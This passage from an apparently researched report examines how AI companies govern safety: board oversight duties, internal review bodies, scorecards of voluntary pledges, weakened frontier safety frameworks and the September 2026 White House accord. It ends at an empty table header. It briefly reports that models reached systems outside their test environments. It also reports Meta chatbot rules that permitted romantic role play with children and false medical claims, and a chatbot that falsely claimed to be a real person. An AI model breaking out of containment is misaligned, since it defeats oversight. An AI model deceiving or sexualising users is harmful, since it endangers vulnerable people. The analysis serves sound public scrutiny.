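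According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the heads of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) signed a White House accord in September 2026, along with Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to designate an independent board committee that would receive reports from its safety teams and outside auditors and make sure problems are fixed. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple did not sign.

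CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to aim for a first meeting of such a committee by 31 January 2027. The White House statement in that report sets a date but names no committees. Meta and Alphabet could assign the job to committees they already have. The accord requires a committee to see that faults are remedied, but does not require that it have the right to block a release. OpenAI went further on paper in September 2024, when it announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the committee's concerns were resolved.

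### What directors can be sued for

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money they recover goes to the company. The most relevant duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. A bad decision or ordinary carelessness is not enough to breach it.

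*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a rare success for shareholders. Contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, and the plaintiffs alleged that the company's board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to an ice cream maker's business. A similar argument could apply to chatbots for teenagers. But a board like Meta's, whose committee receives regular reports on generative AI, already meets much of the first part of the test. Shareholders would have to show that the directors knew of a serious problem and deliberately let it continue.

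The largest case against Meta's directors concerned privacy. Shareholders alleged that the directors had allowed Facebook to break an earlier FTC order, which led to a $5 billion fine in 2019. The parties settled for $190 million on the second day of the trial in July 2025, before Zuckerberg testified, so no judge ruled on whether the directors had failed in their duty. Critics of Meta's share structure, in a statement printed in Meta's proxy, call it the second-largest settlement on record for a suit about directors' oversight. It was still less than 4% of the fine, and directors usually have insurance for such payments, which weakens the deterrent further.

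Another suit tested whether directors must consider harm to people outside the company. James McRitchie, a shareholder with a diversified portfolio, argued that Meta's pursuit of profit damaged the wider economy and therefore his other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in 2024, because directors owe their duty to the company and to its shareholders as holders of that company's shares. These suits can make directors pay attention to the share of the harm that the firm bears (λ in the earlier formula), but not to the rest.

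A suit against Alphabet's directors over alleged antitrust violations changed more than any of the shareholder votes. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Alphabet had agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. That agreement explains the October 2025 committee better than the church pension plan's proposal does. The suit had nothing to do with chatbots, but the committee it produced could examine them. Such suits depend on evidence from board minutes and similar records, and in 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before they sue.

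### Internal and semi-independent bodies

Boards see only a few products. Review staff hold most of the practical power to delay or restrict a product, and Microsoft has the most clearly documented system. Its Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes the company's rules for AI and runs a "sensitive uses" review. Product teams must submit a system if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Management appoints the office's head. The office can attach conditions to a product or advise against it, and difficult cases go to senior executives.

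The process has led Microsoft to give up some business. In 2022, when it introduced a new version of its AI rules, Microsoft stopped offering customers software that claimed to infer emotions, age and gender from faces. It also restricted a service that imitates a person's voice to approved customers with the speaker's consent. These were fairly small products, and Microsoft chose to publicise the decisions, so these cases probably show the process at its best. Microsoft's controls also failed to stop a use that reporters found. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

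Microsoft and OpenAI created a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, that was supposed to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without this approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was a source for the report. Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed the test. Microsoft faced no known consequences beyond bad publicity. The veto failed when speed was most valuable to the company, which was about to challenge Google in search.

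In March 2019 Google appointed eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, its best-known attempt at outside advice, to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council could give advice but had no power to stop anything. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council after nine days, before it had met. Internal reviews continued, and Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide who should get loans.

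The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's ethics. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group. The laboratory's leaders can still argue against a launch, but they have no independent legal right to keep a model out of Google's products.

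Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company only on individual posts. Meta must carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. It must also answer the board's wider recommendations but may reject them. Meta set up the board in 2020 to hear appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram, and pays for it through a trust meant to protect the board's independence. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members. The board now selects new members itself, and the trustees formally appoint them.

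In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on an edited video of President Biden. It agreed that the video could stay up but criticised Meta's rule on manipulated media, which covered only AI-made videos of people appearing to say things they had not said. Meta then widened the rule and began labelling more AI-generated content. In January 2025, however, Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States without consulting the board. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing these changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Shareholders quote this criticism in the proxy statement. Meta kept the main changes. The board cannot stop a chatbot's release or set the formula that ranks the feed.

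Meta's internal risk review probably has more influence over its launches than any other body. Meta calls the review "a central part" of developing products, including AI. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a feature before a product team could launch it. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system usually returns an immediate decision with a list of requirements, which the team then confirms it has met. Meta said that it automated only low-risk decisions and kept human experts for new and complex problems, but NPR's documents indicated that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

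Automation could improve routine reviews if it applies the same rules every time and leaves experts free for the hard cases. The danger is that the system identifies hard cases from the answers of the product team, whose members often want to launch soon and may not recognise a new kind of risk. A human reviewer can ask a question that the form left out. According to NPR, the team also confirms its own completion of the required safety work, which loses some of the benefit of a reviewer outside the team.

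### Does founder control make a firm more careful?

Meta's board defends the dual-class shares by saying they let the company "focus on the long term". Applied to safety, the argument is that an ordinary chief executive who gives up revenue to protect users may anger investors and lose the job, while a controlling founder can wait for the benefits. The board also cites studies in which such share structures did not hurt companies' performance, but these concern returns to shareholders and provide little evidence about effects on users.

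Zuckerberg has sometimes used this freedom for something like safety. In early 2018 he told investors that changes to Facebook, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, and he presented this as good for users. The changes may or may not have made the feed healthier, but investors could not have removed him for making them, so he took less personal risk than a chief executive without voting control would have.

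Zuckerberg has used the same freedom far more visibly to build things. Meta's virtual-reality and wearables division accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Shareholders who want equal votes point out that Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 because its AI spending alarmed investors, and Meta still planned to spend more in 2026. A company that can ignore its investors on this scale can afford more safety work. Stock-market pressure is therefore a poor excuse when Meta declines to do that work, as reports about Zuckerberg's personal decisions on chatbots for teenagers suggest it sometimes has.

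Founder control also does not protect a company from competitive pressure. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but was slow to release it, partly out of concern for its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's management called in Page and Brin to help with the response. *The New York Times* reported in January 2023 that an internal presentation included proposals to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept and to speed up its reviews of possible harms. The founders had enough votes to keep the slower process indefinitely. Microsoft, which had no controlling founder, was hurrying too, so in this case a rival's lead seems to have mattered more than who held the votes.

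## Published commitments: how firms score and how the texts change

Outsiders can read a company's published commitments and check some of them, though they can't sit in on its launch reviews. In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model). They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made images and sound, publish what each model can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

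The companies limited these promises to new generative models more powerful than earlier ones. The promises do not cover models that rank feeds or screen advertisements, or a new chatbot feature that runs on an old model. xAI and the Chinese platform firms did not sign.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024 and did not count press reports or leaks. A company earned a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met.

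Companies averaged 52% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero, according to the published abstract of Wang and colleagues. A longer version of the paper gives 53% overall and, in one place, 23% for weights, mainly because it is inconsistent about Palantir, a data-analysis company. The platform firms scored as follows.

| Commitment (number of indicators) | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Apple |
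|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (3) | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Sharing information (4) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Protecting model weights (3) | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws (2) | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Marking AI-made content (4) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting (7) | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on risks to society (4) | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
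| Work on society's problems (3) | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| All 30 indicators | 77% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 13% |

OpenAI came first with 83%, and Anthropic scored 80%. Apple came last, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

### How Meta scored 67%

Meta earned two of the three points for red-teaming. It described tests by its own staff and outside experts, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that these tests covered a model's ability to copy itself or the effects of giving it tools. Meta earned three of the four points for sharing information, all through its membership of two industry bodies. It lost the fourth because it disclosed no arrangement for telling governments about risks. It earned one point for including its language models in an existing bug bounty programme, and all four points for marking AI-generated content.

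For public reporting, Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 earned five points out of seven. The card described the model's abilities, limits, uses and safety tests, but left out fairness, bias and the results of red-teaming. Three points for research and two for work on society's problems bring the total to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

Meta's zero for protecting weights is harder to interpret because the commitment concerns weights that a company keeps private, and Meta at the time let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. Meta had also written that it intended to guard against theft by insiders, but it gave no evidence that it had done so. Other firms gained points without taking any action. Amazon, for example, earned the point for marking AI-generated audio because its main model didn't produce audio.

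Some of the rankings depend on how the points are weighted. Google ranks above Microsoft when every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when every commitment counts equally, because it did well on the two commitments with few indicators where Google did poorly. The two researchers who separately scored each company agreed on 76% of the scores before discussing the rest. About 50% agreement would be expected by chance, since about half of all the scores were positive.

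More seriously, a score for disclosure can hide bad conduct. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse, but their rule was to credit a constructive step even when the company also did something that contradicted it. They did not consider how Meta's own chatbots talked to children when awarding the point.

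A disclosure score can also miss good practice. Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety staff, because it described a review by that team before products launch. Microsoft did not earn it, although its Office of Responsible AI also reviews products. Wang and colleagues mention Microsoft's responsible AI council but found no evidence about a trust and safety team. The result may have depended as much on what the team was called as on how much power it had.

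The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74% on average, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership added two points, or about 7 percentage points, to a company's score, so most of the gap has some other cause. The forum's members include the companies with the largest AI laboratories, which publish more about their models anyway.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. One of Apple's four points was for privacy, which it also advertises as a reason to buy its phones. These scores fit the theory that firms do the safety work their customers will pay for, but they would look much the same if the indicators that more companies met were easier to meet.

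### Three other scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance did not sign.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI rated the 12 frameworks that companies had published. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Meta scored 23%, 27%, 20% and 15% in these areas, or 21% overall.

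Commitments score higher when their wording is precise and firm. "We will", for example, scores better than "we may consider". On one criterion, Meta scored 75% because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from automated fraud, while Google scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks against a deliberately demanding standard, and the median score was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its competitors would reach 54%, so companies could make better promises using text that already exists. The scores reflect only whether a procedure appears in the framework. A company with a useless procedure could therefore score well, and a score of 18% does not mean that a company controls 18% of its risks. SaferAI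 helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as promises. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers, and the institute averaged their grades. Each reviewer could decide how to weigh the evidence, which allows for context but makes the result hard to reproduce. The institute also has a position on voluntary commitments. When the American government announced a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for companies to share advanced models with it, the institute's chief executive told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks were not enough.

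*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Kevin Klyman, who also worked on the White House study, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. A colleague reviewed his contributions.

| Firm | White House pledges | Frontier framework | Rank among nine firms, July 2026 | Transparency out of 100 |
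|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd | 41 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not rated | not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not rated | 39 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th | 31 |
| Apple | 13% | none published | not rated | not rated |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 7th | 14 |
| Alibaba | did not sign | none published | 5th or 6th | 26 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st | 46 |

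Tencent and ByteDance appear in none of the four. The percentages in different columns measure different things, so only the order within a column means much.

Meta scores one point higher than Google for its framework but lower in the other ratings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes in more detail how a disaster might happen and how it would monitor a model after release, while Google leaves itself more discretion. Other raters also count published research and model cards, and Google produces a great deal of both. Because the scores depend on judgement, a one-point lead is too small to matter.

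xAI shows the gap between promises and practice most clearly. It scored 75% for the protection of whistleblowers and 75% for promising to publish its assessments of risk, both among the better results. Yet it released its Grok 4 model without the model card that its framework had led readers to expect. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and gave the company an F. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI discloses nothing about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

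Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed framework in the meantime, which may explain its rise more than any change in its products. Even the leaders scored well below an A, which is worth 4 points. Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), which adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

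Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers selling only to other businesses are considerably more transparent than other developers. They earn around five times as many points on the data, labour and computing power behind a model. Business customers may demand this information because they will have to answer for the model's mistakes. But the index includes only four such developers, and a few unusually open ones could produce the difference. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than on incentives common to the industry.

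Platform firms that rely on advertising show little sign of scoring worse than the others. Google earns most of its revenue from ads and Amazon from retail and cloud services, yet their transparency scores differ by two points. Google also did better than Amazon and Apple on the White House pledges. These results are weak evidence that advertising is harmless, because the studies mostly examine powerful general models, while the strongest complaints about advertising concern feeds, ads and the time people spend on them.

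### Google's and Meta's revisions

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

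On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. It now promises human oversight, testing, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security.

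That argument may be sincere, but it also suits a company with a growing cloud business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so the contract alone is a weak explanation, though access to later, larger contracts might be worth much more. Meta had also opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that gradually gave up earlier bans on military use.

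Google changed its frontier safety framework on the same day as its principles. In the first version, from May 2024, Google wrote that if a model approached a dangerous level of ability before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take further measures to keep the model below that level. In the February 2025 version, it promised that an internal governance body would approve the safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release. It also recommended levels of security against theft for each dangerous ability. But it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

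The third version of Google's framework, in September 2025, added the risk of AI that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, said more about models that might resist human control, and extended safety reviews to some uses inside the company. The Future of Life Institute credits these additions but asks Google to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The framework has therefore become broader but less binding, and counting its pages or topics would reveal only the first change.

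Meta published its first framework in February 2025, the deadline the Seoul signatories had agreed to. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model could "uniquely enable" one of the listed disasters, Meta would stop developing it. If the model gave significant help without making the disaster possible, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. Stelling and colleagues rate the promise to stop development as one of the four clearest of its kind, but mark it down for the word "uniquely", because a model that only matched a dangerous rival model would not trigger the halt.

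By mid-2026, Meta had added provisions on loss of control (AI acting against its operators' wishes) and more detail on how it identifies risks. The institute's reviewers welcomed the detail, but they also list Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

Meta also became more cautious in its public position on releasing model weights. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued at length that releasing them was good for Meta and for the world. A year later, he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Keeping weights private also keeps them from competitors, so Meta's safety argument now matches its commercial interest. Its earlier argument for openness did too, because Meta earned its money from ads and could afford to give models away.

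### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies now reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements in that case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. Google's warning that its protocols may depend on other developers has a comparable effect, as does Meta's use of the word "uniquely".

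A company can reasonably argue that its safety commitments should depend on what its rivals do. If a thief can steal an equally capable model from a careless company, expensive security at Google protects nobody. A careful company that pauses may also lose customers and influence to a careless one without making the world safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *Time* a similar reason in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

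But every company can make the same argument by pointing to the others. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% if no company offers a model without safeguards, 3% if one does and 3.2% if two do. When two companies do, each can claim that it adds only 0.2 percentage points, even though together they add 2.2. If both compared the risk with a world in which neither offered such a model, both would have a strong reason to install safeguards.

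A conditional promise could in theory support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back because each knows that if it cheats, the other will speed up. For that to work, the companies would need to see one another's safeguards and return to the stricter rules when a rival did. But the clauses describe when a company may relax its standards much more clearly than when it would tighten them again.

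The timing of the changes offers only weak support for the race models, which predict that firms loosen promises when a rival overtakes them. Google's revisions came 15 days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. But Donald Trump took office the day R1 came out and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, which lowered the legal risk of looser promises. Either event could have encouraged Google, but it had probably started drafting before both. Anthropic's change does not fit the prediction well, since the company was hardly behind its rivals in early 2026.

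### The late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models, covering safety tests and limitations. When TechCrunch asked about the delay, a Google manager said the release was experimental and Google would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added more detail later.

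In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model at issue.

A trial release lets a company find faults before it relies on a product, and a report written in a hurry may be a poor one. But people could already use the model, and calling it experimental did nothing to protect them. If a company may choose the label, it can also choose when its duty to report begins. The White House study could not have detected this, because it relied on documents published by the end of 2024 and did not score how soon they appeared. It gave Google six of the seven points for public reporting.

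xAI went further than delay. In a draft framework, it set numerical limits on dangerous abilities, then removed them from the final version of August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability.

### Positions on binding rules

The companies intended to keep the White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. How they act when such regulations arrive is therefore relevant to assessing their record.

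Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks as well. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were not on the first list of signatories.

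Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would hold back European companies that build on AI models. Google signed the code but shared some of these worries, warning at the time that the act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI.

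Meta must still comply with the act despite refusing to sign, but it must show compliance in its own way and can expect more questions from regulators. It may have refused because it has far fewer European business customers for its models than Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell models through their clouds to businesses that want suppliers with documented compliance. That would fit Tsoy's model, in which business customers pay for safety. The copyright chapter may have mattered as much, though, and refusing to sign is not evidence that Meta's models are less safe.

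The size of a penalty may influence how companies write their promises. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about $6 billion. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million, less than three minutes of Meta's revenue, for each violation of a company's own framework.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. A promise to test a model "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test it every three months. Companies already had a similar reason for vagueness, since American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims and a regulator can more easily prove that a specific claim was false. If the law enforces only what companies choose to write, it may make their promises more reliable but less demanding. Minimum requirements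 for a framework's contents would reduce the problem.

The companies have also tried to influence regulation. In 2024, Google and Meta opposed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Meta objected that the developer of a freely available model would be held responsible for what other people did with it. Elon Musk supported the bill, even though his company, xAI, has one of the worst records on the scorecards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

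In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban American states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Different state laws can be expensive to follow, and a company may want one national law without wanting a weak one. But the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with a national safety law. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Microsoft's part in the lobbying is hard to reconcile with its 2023 proposal that developers of the most capable models should need a government licence.

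Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $24 million the year before. The total covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety, privacy and tax, so it doesn't show how much concerned AI. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was also preparing to spend $65 million on state elections to support politicians friendly to the AI industry. Meta says it wants to prevent inconsistent state laws, which it argues would hold back American investment.

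Companies outside the platform business have entered politics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is among the main donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules and raised about $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Neither Microsoft nor Apple is publicly known to have a comparable election fund for AI policy.

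Meta's $65 million is about 0.03% of its annual revenue, so this campaign has little effect on what it can spend on safety. Political spending matters more for how it could change incentives. If it prevents laws that would make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, λ in the formula from the theory section stays low, and so does the most profitable level of safety spending. The Future of Life Institute asks Google DeepMind and OpenAI to bring their policy positions into line with their safety promises. A company can oppose a bad law without opposing all regulation, but that defence is more convincing when the company also names a binding rule it would accept.

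### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports, the companies agreed to set up four layers of control over their frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without being told to.
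2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The concern about break-ins was not hypothetical. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

The outside audit could be a real change for the platform firms. Stelling and colleagues had given Google, Meta and xAI 10% each for their commitments to external audit. For internal audit, Meta scored zero and the other two 10%. None of the three scored above 10% for oversight by a board committee. These scores describe the firms' published frameworks. Meta and Alphabet did have board committees with related duties, but none of the three firms had promised the full arrangement before.

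It is much less clear what would count as keeping the promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. A company could hire a consultancy to confirm that its procedures exist and never learn whether they work. This might happen under a policy like Anthropic's earlier one, which limited the yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". At a minimum, a convincing audit would need a published scope and a named auditor who is free to report bad news. All 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

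Wang and colleagues had drawn three lessons from the 2023 commitments: promises should be precise, they should fit each company's role, and the public should be able to verify them. The accord's signatories were somewhat more precise, at least about who should check whom. They ignored the second lesson, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same duties as Meta, which offers a chatbot to billions of people. None of the four layers includes a public report. The risks named in the accord also do not include harm from feeds, ads or companion chatbots.

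The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories acknowledged that governments might later turn the measures into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens.

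The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Business Standard. After the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories publish within six months an account of what they had done. On that schedule, an account for the accord would be due by the end of March 2027, but the companies have not promised one.

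## Internal documents from leaks and lawsuits

A company's internal emails, slides and rulebooks are better evidence of what it knew and why it acted than its public commitments, because employees write them for one another, usually without expecting an outsider to read them. Some become public when an employee gives them to a journalist, who publishes extracts with the company's reply. Others come out through discovery in lawsuits, usually as short quotations in a court filing. The full documents often stay sealed, so readers may see only one sentence of a long exchange.

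Leakers and plaintiffs choose which documents to reveal, so the documents seldom show how common a problem was. Suppose one company rejects 30 of 1,000 safety proposals because they would cost too much revenue, and another rejects 300 of 1,000 for the same reason. If plaintiffs quoted 20 rejections from each company, the court records would not show that the second rejected ten times as many.

Selective disclosure is less of a problem for general rules than for individual messages, because a written standard or numerical threshold applies to every case until someone changes it. A message records only what one person thought at the time, and a plaintiff can make that view look more common than it was. Meta's chatbot rules and its threshold for banning advertisers are therefore more informative than most of the emails.

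### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined which answers the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's AI products should treat as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. The article is on the website of The Pulitzer Prizes, which honoured it together with Horwitz's later reports on scams.

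Meta's rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and gave examples of acceptable romantic role play with a minor. A chatbot could praise a child's looks but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or invent a story about a public figure as long as it added that the story was untrue. In one example, it could recommend healing crystals for advanced cancer, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

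The rules also placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Reuters reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died after falling in March 2025 on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real and given him an address.

Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children in August 2025, after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta banned content that sexualises children. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* adds that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters flagged and declined to provide the new version. Meta still allowed romantic role play with adults.

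A Meta representative also described the passages as hypotheticals rather than actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. This defence is weak because raters follow such examples when they score a chatbot's answers in training. The claim that the passages were an error is more plausible, since a lawyer approving 200 pages may not read every example. But if so, approval by several departments gave much less protection than it appeared to.

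The leak did not show who wrote the examples or how long they were in force. The day after the article appeared, Hawley (2025), a Republican senator, demanded every draft of the rules and the names of the people who had changed them. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, asked how examples got into the document and whether red teams used it. Red teams' use of it matters because testers who follow a faulty rulebook will pass the answers it wrongly allows.

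### The New Mexico filings

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms, and later won a judgment worth $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. The state's attorney general obtained emails and messages through discovery about the chatbots that Meta released in early 2024. A filing that quotes them became public in January 2026. The table is based on the Reuters report on the filing, which Newsmax carried. "U18" was staff shorthand for characters or users under 18.

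| Date | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
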